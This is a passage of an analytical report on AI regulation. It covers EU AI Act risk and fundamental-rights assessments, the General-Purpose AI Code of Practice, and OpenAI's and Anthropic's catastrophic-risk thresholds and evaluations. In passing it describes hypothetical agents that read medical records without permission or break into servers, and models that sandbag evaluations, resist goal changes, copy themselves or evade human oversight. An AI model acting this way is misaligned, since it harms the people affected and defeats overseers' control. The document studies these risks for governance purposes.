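Article 27 is closer to the way human rights specialists work, because it starts from the people affected and the place where the deployer will use the system. Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the amended text, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, it must describe:

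- the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and how people can complain.

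The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank with the loan assistant would probably have to carry out an assessment. So would a city council that uses AI to screen job applicants, but a supermarket chain using the same software would not.

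The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work but weakens the main advantage of Article 27, the assessor's knowledge of the local setting.

Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to measure a disparity, compare the risks with a limit or abandon a system whose risks look serious. The six items also omit the Amsterdam Participation Council's question of whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. Like Amsterdam, a deployer could write its assessment and go ahead anyway, though other laws might stop it.

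Much will depend on the questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office has to write for deployers. The legal scholar Mantelero (2024) set out the elements of a possible template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. In December 2025 the AI Office was still preparing the official template with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it does not appear to have finished.

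### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems, including Article 27, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

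The first standard to be published, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and according to Digital Policy Alert it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard may help a provider run an orderly process, but the provider still has to decide which risks to accept.

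The risk management standard is further behind. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on the draft until 11 November 2026 and sells the German and English text from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations work. Her request is reasonable because the standards will shape how companies treat people's rights.

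Some systems could stay exempt from the new rules for much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale years later without an Article 9 risk assessment. But software companies change their products often, so many products would lose this exemption.

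### Multiplying probability by severity

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. It doesn't specify how to combine the two. The obvious method is to multiply:

expected harm = probability × severity

If a system can cause several kinds of harm, the assessor adds up the products.

In an invented example, System A processes benefit payments, and its mistakes make one payment in ten a week late. System B helps officials decide asylum claims, and its mistakes lead to a wrongful refusal in one case in 1,000. Someone has given the late payment a severity of 10 and the wrongful refusal a severity of 1,000.

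| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Late benefit payment | Wrongful refusal of asylum |
| Probability per case | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Severity | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm per case | 1 | 1 |
| Severity first, with a cut-off of 100 | Needs no further check | Goes on to a check of probability |
| Probability first, with a cut-off of 0.01 | Goes on to a check of severity | Needs no further check |

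Over 10,000 cases, System A makes 1,000 payments late and System B causes 10 wrongful refusals. If a wrongful refusal counts as 100 times as severe as a late payment, multiplying probability by severity gives both systems the same expected harm, so any threshold for expected harm would put them in the same class. Most people would probably still want a regulator to look at System B first.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes a "severity-first" rule that would do this. The regulator sorts systems by how bad the harm would be and estimates the probability of harm only for those above a severity cut-off. A regulator could instead start with probability, but would then drop System B without considering what a mistake does to an asylum seeker.

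Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first. For instance, it generally prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, without first requiring an assessment of how likely harm is in a particular case. Annex III lists uses that could have severe effects, and a low probability of harm matters only later, as a reason to treat a particular system more leniently. Putting severity first fits the Act's structure better than multiplying probability by severity, although the Act's definition of risk gives neither priority.

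Severity alone does not explain the Act's classifications, however. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons but not to monitor staff, even if the intrusion is the same. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act also weighs the benefits of a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. This resembles how a court decides whether an interference with a right is justified.

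A severity-first rule can also ignore small harms that happen very often. If System A handled a million payments, 100,000 would be late, and some of the recipients might miss their rent. The assessor would have to decide whether to count the harm as a late payment, with a severity of 10, or an eviction, with a severity of perhaps 500.

These severity figures are the weakest part of the calculation. Nothing in the Act makes a wrongful refusal exactly 100 times as bad as a late payment. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission concluded that the Act's effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts sometimes put a price on a violation. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensated one person's loss, and it would be odd to use it as the general price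 of a privacy violation.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms that have no common unit. A ranking is enough for a severity-first rule, which only has to separate severe harms from less severe ones. Multiplication requires a measure of how much worse one harm is than another, which a ranking can't provide.

### Risk hacking and the way out of the high-risk class

Providers have a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lowest risk estimate. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a method this way "risk hacking". They warn of it but don't report any company doing it, which is unsurprising because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

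A provider can make a risk look smaller by choosing which event to measure. The chance that System B causes a wrongful refusal is 0.1% in any one case. If officials use it for 10,000 cases a year, the chance that it causes at least one wrongful refusal during the year is above 99.99%. Both figures are correct, and a provider could report the smaller one.

A provider could also collect very little data. If System B's provider tests it on 200 cases, there is an 82% chance that none of them will produce a wrongful refusal. In that case, the provider could estimate the probability of a wrongful refusal as zero. Multiplying that by any severity gives zero, so the system would appear to carry no risk.

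A more cautious assessor would use the highest probability consistent with the same 200 cases, which is about 1.5% at 95% confidence. This gives an expected harm of 15 per case instead of 0. The true figure in this example is 1. The cautious method also removes the incentive to test less, because a smaller sample makes the estimated risk larger. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below 0.1%, the provider would need about 3,000 cases without a wrongful refusal.

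Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would make hacking harder, but small companies may struggle to pay for the testing, and some harms are so rare that no affordable sample would contain one.

A low estimate of risk is especially useful to a provider when it decides whether its own system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system for an Annex III use is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Smart Check would therefore have remained high-risk,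 whereas software that sorts application forms into folders would probably be exempt.

The provider makes this decision itself. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can request the assessment. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information required. The public gets less information about systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, where a mistake can be very serious.

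FRA gives the example of software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish their country of origin. A provider could call this preparatory work, since an official makes the decision. But if the software is wrong and the official trusts it, the person could lose protection. FRA wants the four conditions to be read narrowly. The Commission has been working on guidelines, which were still a draft in June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

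### What providers and deployers assessed

FRA's study also shows how organisations assessed AI before the new rules. Between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews with likely providers and deployers of high-risk systems and with experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews.

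None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. No interviewees in education mentioned the right to education, none in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence.

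Some interviewees also disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. This is worrying because the provider's own answer will determine whether most of the duties apply. In a 2023 review of more than 100 business systems, which FRA cites, it was unclear whether 40% of them were high-risk. Lawmakers added the exemption in Article 6(3) after that review, which gives companies another provision to interpret.

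The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA warns that the people overseeing a system can trust its output too readily and can be biased themselves, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common these practices are across Europe. They also took place when the Act had only just come into force and many interviewees were waiting for guidance on it. Awareness of discrimination had improved since FRA's similar study in 2020, and several interviewees expected the Act to help them build better systems. Still, those working on police software didn't mention the presumption of innocence, a striking omission because the principle is much older than the Act.

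The pattern probably exists because data protection law already requires some organisations to write impact assessments, and bias has well-known statistical tests. There is no comparable test of whether a school's software interferes with a child's right to education. Several interviewees asked for templates and training, which may help them find more of the rights at stake but could also lead them to fill in the form without thinking carefully about those rights.

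### Arguments over the hybrid

Limits on toxic metals in toys help explain Almada and Petit's warning about this hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights. Such a limit works because everyone can measure the metal, and a toy below the limit is legally safe. Rights don't have a level below which violations stop counting. A person whom System B deprives of asylum has just as strong a claim whether the system wrongs one applicant in 10 or one in 1,000.

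Some legal scholars whom Gasiola and colleagues cite see rights as moral boundaries and find something contradictory in measuring what a right is worth. In their view, a company that calculates an acceptable rate of violations has misunderstood its obligation.

The main argument for the hybrid is that it creates duties before anyone is harmed. A court usually acts only after a victim complains, and the victim has to know that something went wrong. Rejected applicants in New York usually can't know this. Article 9 requires the provider to look for problems whether or not anyone complains.

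Enforcement may also be easier, because manufacturers and regulators already know how to work with technical files and conformity assessments, and authorities can order a dangerous product off the market. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect rights can ask for a system's documentation and, in some situations, for technical tests. After the Omnibus, they make these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

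Measuring harm is also more compatible with rights law than critics of the practice suggest. Gasiola and colleagues point out that EU courts already consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. An estimate that System B wrongly refuses one applicant in 1,000 doesn't justify any of those refusals, but an authority could use it to identify that the system needs attention.

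The critics are right that an acceptable average can't settle an individual's claim, but this is a weak reason to stop measuring. For most Annex III uses, the same company sets the limit, estimates the risk and checks its own compliance, which is a more serious problem. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Some data protection authorities already struggle to resource their existing work.

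### When an agent leaves its intended purpose

Lichkovski and colleagues tried to test AI against EU law more directly with EU-Agent-Bench, a benchmark they published in 2025. It gives an AI agent an ordinary request and a set of software tools, and the agent can complete the task lawfully or unlawfully. The scenarios cover areas such as data protection and discrimination. The benchmark compares the agent's tool use with a rubric that cites the relevant legislation. The researchers also tested agents whose instructions included the relevant legal text and an explicit order to comply.

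The user's request in these scenarios is harmless, so the benchmark measures whether the agent breaks the law without being asked to. It works best for rules that a rubric can capture. It is fairly easy to score whether an agent sent personal data to the wrong recipient, but harder to score whether a welfare investigation is proportionate. A high score wouldn't show that a provider complies with the AI Act, because the Act mostly regulates how the provider assesses and documents its system.

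An assessment under Article 9 could miss this kind of behaviour because it starts from the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse. The draft risk standard follows the Act in defining this as use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The standard defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

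An employer could use an agent exactly as the provider intended, to rank employees for promotion, and the agent could still open their medical records without permission. This would not be misuse, and if the rankings were good, the agent's performance would be good too. A careful provider should still find the problem, because Article 9 covers foreseeable risks that arise during intended use, and the Omnibus mentions "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk rules address. But a provider that builds its tests around ranking employees may never check which other files the agent opens.

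The gap is wider for agents whose intended purpose is not on the high-risk list in Annex III, such as most agents that write ordinary business software. If one of these agents broke into another company's server while trying to finish a task, the damage could be much greater than anything a hiring tool does, yet Article 9 would not have required its provider to look for that risk. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may cover the model inside the agent.

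Article 14, on human oversight, adds some protection by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. For the promotion agent, this could mean a log of every file it opens and a way to interrupt it. These measures could work even against behaviour that nobody predicted.

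Human oversight under Article 14 works only if someone notices a problem in time. Suppose an AI agent takes 2,000 actions overnight, three of which open medical records, and a supervisor checks a random 5% of the log the next morning. The supervisor has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the three, and by then the agent has already read the files. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate for the supervisor, and the standard meant to cover human oversight in more detail was still a draft in May 2026.

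## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, but general-purpose models have no single purpose. The Act therefore has separate rules for the companies that develop these models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk".

The Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights, public security or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

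Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can do this. Nine independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but following it does not conclusively prove that a provider has met its legal obligations.

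### How discrimination left the list

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories could choose to add others, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The drafters asked for advice on where to put AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

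The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) divided risks into two tiers. Signatories had to treat five "selected" risks as systemic, and had to consider a second group when looking for further risks. Discrimination stayed in the top tier. The drafters worried about models making high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people and passing discriminatory patterns on to many products. They excluded intentional misuse, so an employer telling a model to reject women would not have counted as a discrimination risk under the draft.

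They said they chose the five risks by considering the legal definition, the nature of the harm, whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model providers could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it.

In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the top tier to four risks and moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". Signatories had to select a risk from that list only if they could reasonably foresee their model posing it and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. The third draft also dropped the practical criteria published with the second.

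The Commission released the final Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The final version kept the four risks but made the search for other risks more demanding.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Must assess | May add |
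| Second draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; discrimination | Must assess | Must consider |
| Third draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; manipulation | For potential consideration | For potential consideration |
| Final Code | The same four | Must consider, and assess if systemic | Must consider, and assess if systemic |

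The drafters also moved automated AI research from its own entry into the description of loss of control, so signatories still have to assess it.

### Two routes into the assessment

Appendix 1.4 of the final Code contains the four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
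- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Under Measure 2.1, signatories must assess all four specified systemic risks, even those they think their own model does not pose. Fundamental rights appear only in the description of manipulation, which mentions exploiting people based on characteristics such as race or sex.

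Appendix 1.1 is much broader. It names five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, intimate images made without consent, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression. A signatory must list the risks of these types that its model could pose, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic.

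A rights risk such as discrimination can return to the assessment if a signatory identifies it as systemic. The signatory must then do almost the same work as for the risk of biological weapons. It must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin.

The remaining difference is how the signatory decides what is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached. OpenAI, for example, has written a framework to meet the Code. For a rights risk, a signatory may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

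Suppose a company tests its new model on job applications and finds that it favours one group by 2 percentage points. The Code doesn't specify whether the company should treat this as a systemic risk. If the company's two-year-old model has the same gap, the company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and end its assessment. If it decides that the risk is systemic, it might instead consider a scenario in which 5,000 employers use the model, run further tests with swapped names, and set 0.5 points as the largest acceptable gap.

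Either way, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report describing how it identified its risks. The AI Office could then challenge a poor reason for leaving discrimination out. This improves on the third draft, but the company still makes the first decision, much as a provider decides whether its own system is high-risk.

### Capabilities and propensities

The Code also lists possible sources of systemic risk, including 14 model capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and copying itself. One entry, absent from the third draft, covers capabilities that could cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights.

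A separate list names ten propensities, or things a model tends to do. These include discriminatory bias, producing misinformation, resisting changes to its goals, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legally protected interests. A third list covers circumstances such as the number of users, the tools a model can reach and how closely people supervise it.

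Discrimination fits poorly into this scheme because it is mainly a propensity, while the legal definition and the tiers both start from capabilities. A model becomes more dangerous as a weapons adviser when it learns more biology, but it doesn't need any special ability to favour one name over another. A company must include capabilities in each tier and may add propensities.

Loss of control fits better because it involves both capability and tendency. An agent that breaks into another company's server needs the skill to do it and some tendency to act without permission. Unlike Article 9, the Code requires signatories to assess loss of control whatever product the model is used in.

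The Code also requires some protection before release. It counts AI models, as well as disgruntled employees, as insider threats. Signatories must use measures such as sandboxes, which isolate a model from other computers, to make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. A company must complete the full risk assessment before it places the model on the market, but during development it may use lighter tests that don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour. A model could therefore misbehave inside the company before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

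The Code would still be hard to apply to a smaller breach, such as the promotion agent opening three medical records. The breach might be evidence of lawlessness, but the full assessment would apply only if the company connected it with a much larger risk.

### Evaluations and outside evaluators

For each systemic risk, a signatory must run evaluations that are at least "state of the art". The Code's options include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Evaluators can also build "model organisms", which are models trained to have a particular flaw so that researchers can study it.

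The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Such a test of a hiring agent might reveal that it reads medical records, even if the testers set out to study manipulation.

The Code sets three standards for rigour. Flaws in the method must not distort the result (internal validity), the result must be a good guide to behaviour outside the test (external validity), and other researchers must be able to reproduce the evaluation. The third draft also asked that results be good enough for a major machine learning conference or a leading scientific journal. The final text omits this benchmark, so evaluators and the AI Office have more room to disagree about what is rigorous enough.

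Testers must also try hard to bring out what the model can do. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, testers must be at least as good as those criminals at extracting dangerous help from it. They must guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The test team should have suitable experience, enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

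A signatory must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation in its Model Report. These would help the AI Office understand a test but would rarely reveal an uncommon failure. If a model behaves dangerously in 2% of cases, there is about a 90% chance that none of the five examples will show it. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and the signatory must provide, without being asked, any example that materially affects its understanding of the risk.

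Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They can't depend on the company financially, and the company can't control their conclusions. One of the Code's two exceptions applies when a company has searched properly for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model". This saves repeated work on minor updates. However, a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, provided the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.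 The drafters warned in the third draft that too broad an exception of this kind could become a "big loop-hole".

Outside evaluators test the systemic risks that the company has identified. If the company drops a rights risk such as discrimination at the identification stage, the Code doesn't require anyone, including outside evaluators, to evaluate it.

### The case for leaving rights to other laws

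The drafters gave two reasons for shortening the list of risks in the third draft. They wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also wrote that some of the removed risks were serious but "better addressed" by the Act's rules for AI systems and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

There is a good practical case for this. An employer knows what a job requires and who applies for it, whereas the company that trained the model usually doesn't. The system around the model also matters, as Roy, Majumdar and Deb showed when they tested résumé screeners. A bias test of the model alone could easily give the wrong answer about a particular hiring tool.

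But some discrimination is visible only across many employers. Suppose five employers use different tools, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is 1 in 100,000. If the employers all use the same model and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases, so none of them would notice that the shared model was causing some people to be rejected by all five employers. The model's provider is better placed to discover this.

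The second draft's authors had apparently accepted this division of labour. They considered whether model providers could meaningfully assess a risk and still selected discrimination. The other laws don't fill the gap very well either:

- The Act's high-risk rules would cover hiring tools, but most of those rules now start in December 2027. The drafters could not have known about that delay in March 2025.
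- Data protection law covers personal data and some automated decisions, but it is not mainly a law about testing models for bias.
- The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess effects on fundamental rights. An employer's private screening tool is not one of these.
- The Digital Markets Act is mainly about the market power of large technology companies.

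The drafters' argument is therefore strongest for harms on social media and weakest for harms from a model that thousands of separate businesses use to make decisions about people.

### Objections from legislators and civil society

Later in March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act told the Commission that they had never intended assessments of rights risks to be voluntary. They pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, and argued that a code of practice can't narrow a law agreed by elected legislators. In their view, a model's capabilities help determine whether its provider has to assess systemic risks, and any provider with that duty has to assess risks to rights as well as to safety.

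Their first point is strong. Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, lists bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the systemic risks, and an interpretation that always excluded discrimination would make that passage nearly pointless. Their argument about capabilities is weaker, because the Act's definition requires the risk itself, as well as the model, to be connected to high-impact capabilities. Lawmakers may have intended a broader definition than the one they wrote.

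Critics overstated how voluntary the third draft was, since it required signatories to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee. But their worry was justified, because in practice each company would decide which risks were foreseeable and specific enough.

Civil society groups made similar objections. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, noted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that none of the recital's examples of bias, discrimination and privacy harm had made the selected list. In a joint letter, also published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the draft included rights only "on an informational basis". They feared that this would make the Code a poor model for future technical standards, because it didn't indicate where to start investigating rights.

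The final text partly addresses that complaint. Signatories now have to consider each of the five types of risk, but the Code still doesn't specify how to measure discrimination or what level of it is unacceptable.

The groups also argued that the draft departed from an international consensus, citing the first *International AI Safety Report*. This argument is less convincing now that the second edition has dropped bias and privacy. However, a decision about a scientific report's scope is a weak reason to narrow a legal duty.

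### Must a systemic risk come from the most advanced models?

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects to both the Act's definition and the Code. It argues that weaker models can also cause large-scale discrimination, and considers three ways to interpret the requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities.

| What must be specific? | Would discrimination qualify? | Main difficulty |
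|---|---|---|
| The whole category of risk must be new to the most advanced models | No | Older models can also help with cyberattacks and weapons, so these might not qualify either |
| The risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models | Only if those models make it significantly worse | A large but unchanged risk doesn't count |
| The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if others share them | Probably | It doesn't fit well with the rest of the Act or the AI Office's guidelines |

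Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition, but conclude that the middle interpretation is the best reading of the law. Suppose an older model and a new one both wrongly reject applications from a minority group at a rate 2 percentage points higher than applications from the majority. If employers use the older model for 40 million applications from the minority group and the new one for 5 million, the older model causes 800,000 extra rejections and the new one 100,000. Oddly, neither model's discrimination counts as systemic under this interpretation, because the new model hasn't made discrimination worse.

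A company or regulator could reply that greater capability does increase the risk. Employers might let a very capable model run the whole hiring process but use a weaker one only to sort CVs. The same bias would then affect more decisions, with fewer people checking them. This seems plausible and would give the AI Office a reason to expect some assessment of discrimination even under the middle interpretation. Supporting the argument would require evidence about how employers use each model, which is much harder to get than a benchmark score.

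Changing the Code alone would not resolve the whole objection. Even if discrimination were added as a fifth specified risk, providers of weaker models would have no duty to assess it, because the Act's rules on systemic risk don't apply to them. Hacker and colleagues propose that the law first define a systemic risk by the harm it could do, and then separately decide which companies have to assess it. Legislators could still exempt small companies to save them money without implying that their models are harmless.

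The definition of systemic risk explains much of the final list, but probably not all of it. Difficulty of measurement does not convincingly explain why discrimination was dropped, because researchers have tested for it for decades and can easily run the tests on a model. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension between extreme risks and rights during the negotiations, and note that including rights would have made providers' costs harder to predict. A company can count the days a weapons test takes, but would find it harder to budget for every right a general-purpose model might affect.

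### Signatories and enforcement

By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to show in another way that it meets the same legal obligations under the Act, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright.

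The one chapter of the code that xAI signed lists intimate images made without consent as an example of a risk. By signing it, xAI agreed to consider this harm to people's rights when deciding which systemic risks its models pose.

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also use the Code's documentation to ask a company, for example, why it excluded discrimination, and to request the tests behind that decision. Companies will take Appendix 1.1 seriously or not depending largely on whether the AI Office asks such questions.

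The public gets less information. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. A reader might not learn whether the company rejected discrimination as a risk after considering it or barely considered it.

A developer can publish a good score on a bias benchmark in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, without having assessed discrimination as a systemic risk. That assessment would also require a scenario of how the harm could spread, an estimate of its probability and severity, and a reason for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

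## OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks for catastrophic risk

The EU Code of Practice takes much of its method from the companies it covers. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023, and other developers, including OpenAI, wrote similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for the frontier AI laws of California and New York. OpenAI and Anthropic both use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

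### From a threat model to a decision

A threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who might cause a disaster and how an AI model could help. One threat model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns terrorists with only basic technical training. A capable enough model might help more of them make a known biological or chemical weapon.

OpenAI turned this worry into a threshold called "High". A model reaches it if it gives such novices meaningful help towards a known weapon, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches a higher threshold, called "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention.

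The fixed date is important because small increases in risk can add up across models. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each new model adds 2 percentage points. Every model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but by the fifth model the chance is 12%, six times what it was in 2021.

To decide whether a new model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI goes through these steps:

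1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They have chosen in advance the scores that would suggest it may have reached a threshold.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews the safeguards and judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
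5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

OpenAI can release a model above its High threshold if the safeguards are good enough, whereas a toy with too much of a toxic metal can't be sold at all. The safeguards might include monitoring, limits on who gets access, or refusals that hold up against determined users. For a model at the Critical threshold, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

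OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The safeguards that follow from a test result can therefore depend partly on what other companies are doing.

### Three kinds of evidence

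Nobody can safely test whether a novice can build a weapon, so companies rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, contains a good selection of this evidence. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can access it. For many of the weapons tests, Anthropic used a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what information the model can provide.

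Automated proxy tests are the easiest to repeat. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. These scores don't show that a novice could do the work in a laboratory, which also takes equipment and practical skill. Anthropic plans to retire another of its automated biology tests because it increasingly doubts that a high-scoring design would work.

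In expert red-teaming, specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated how much it helped. A score of 0 meant the model was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search, and 4 meant it gave rare insights that few experts could provide. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The median score in biology was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Because the ratings varied this much, the choice of experts could easily affect the verdict.

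An uplift trial comes closest to the threat model. Researchers randomly divide novices into a group with the model and a group without it, give both a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and compare the results:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 6 of 20 novices succeeded with the model and 2 of 20 without it, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. But a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 24% of the time even if the model made no difference. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but it would cost more and take longer while the company waits to release the model.

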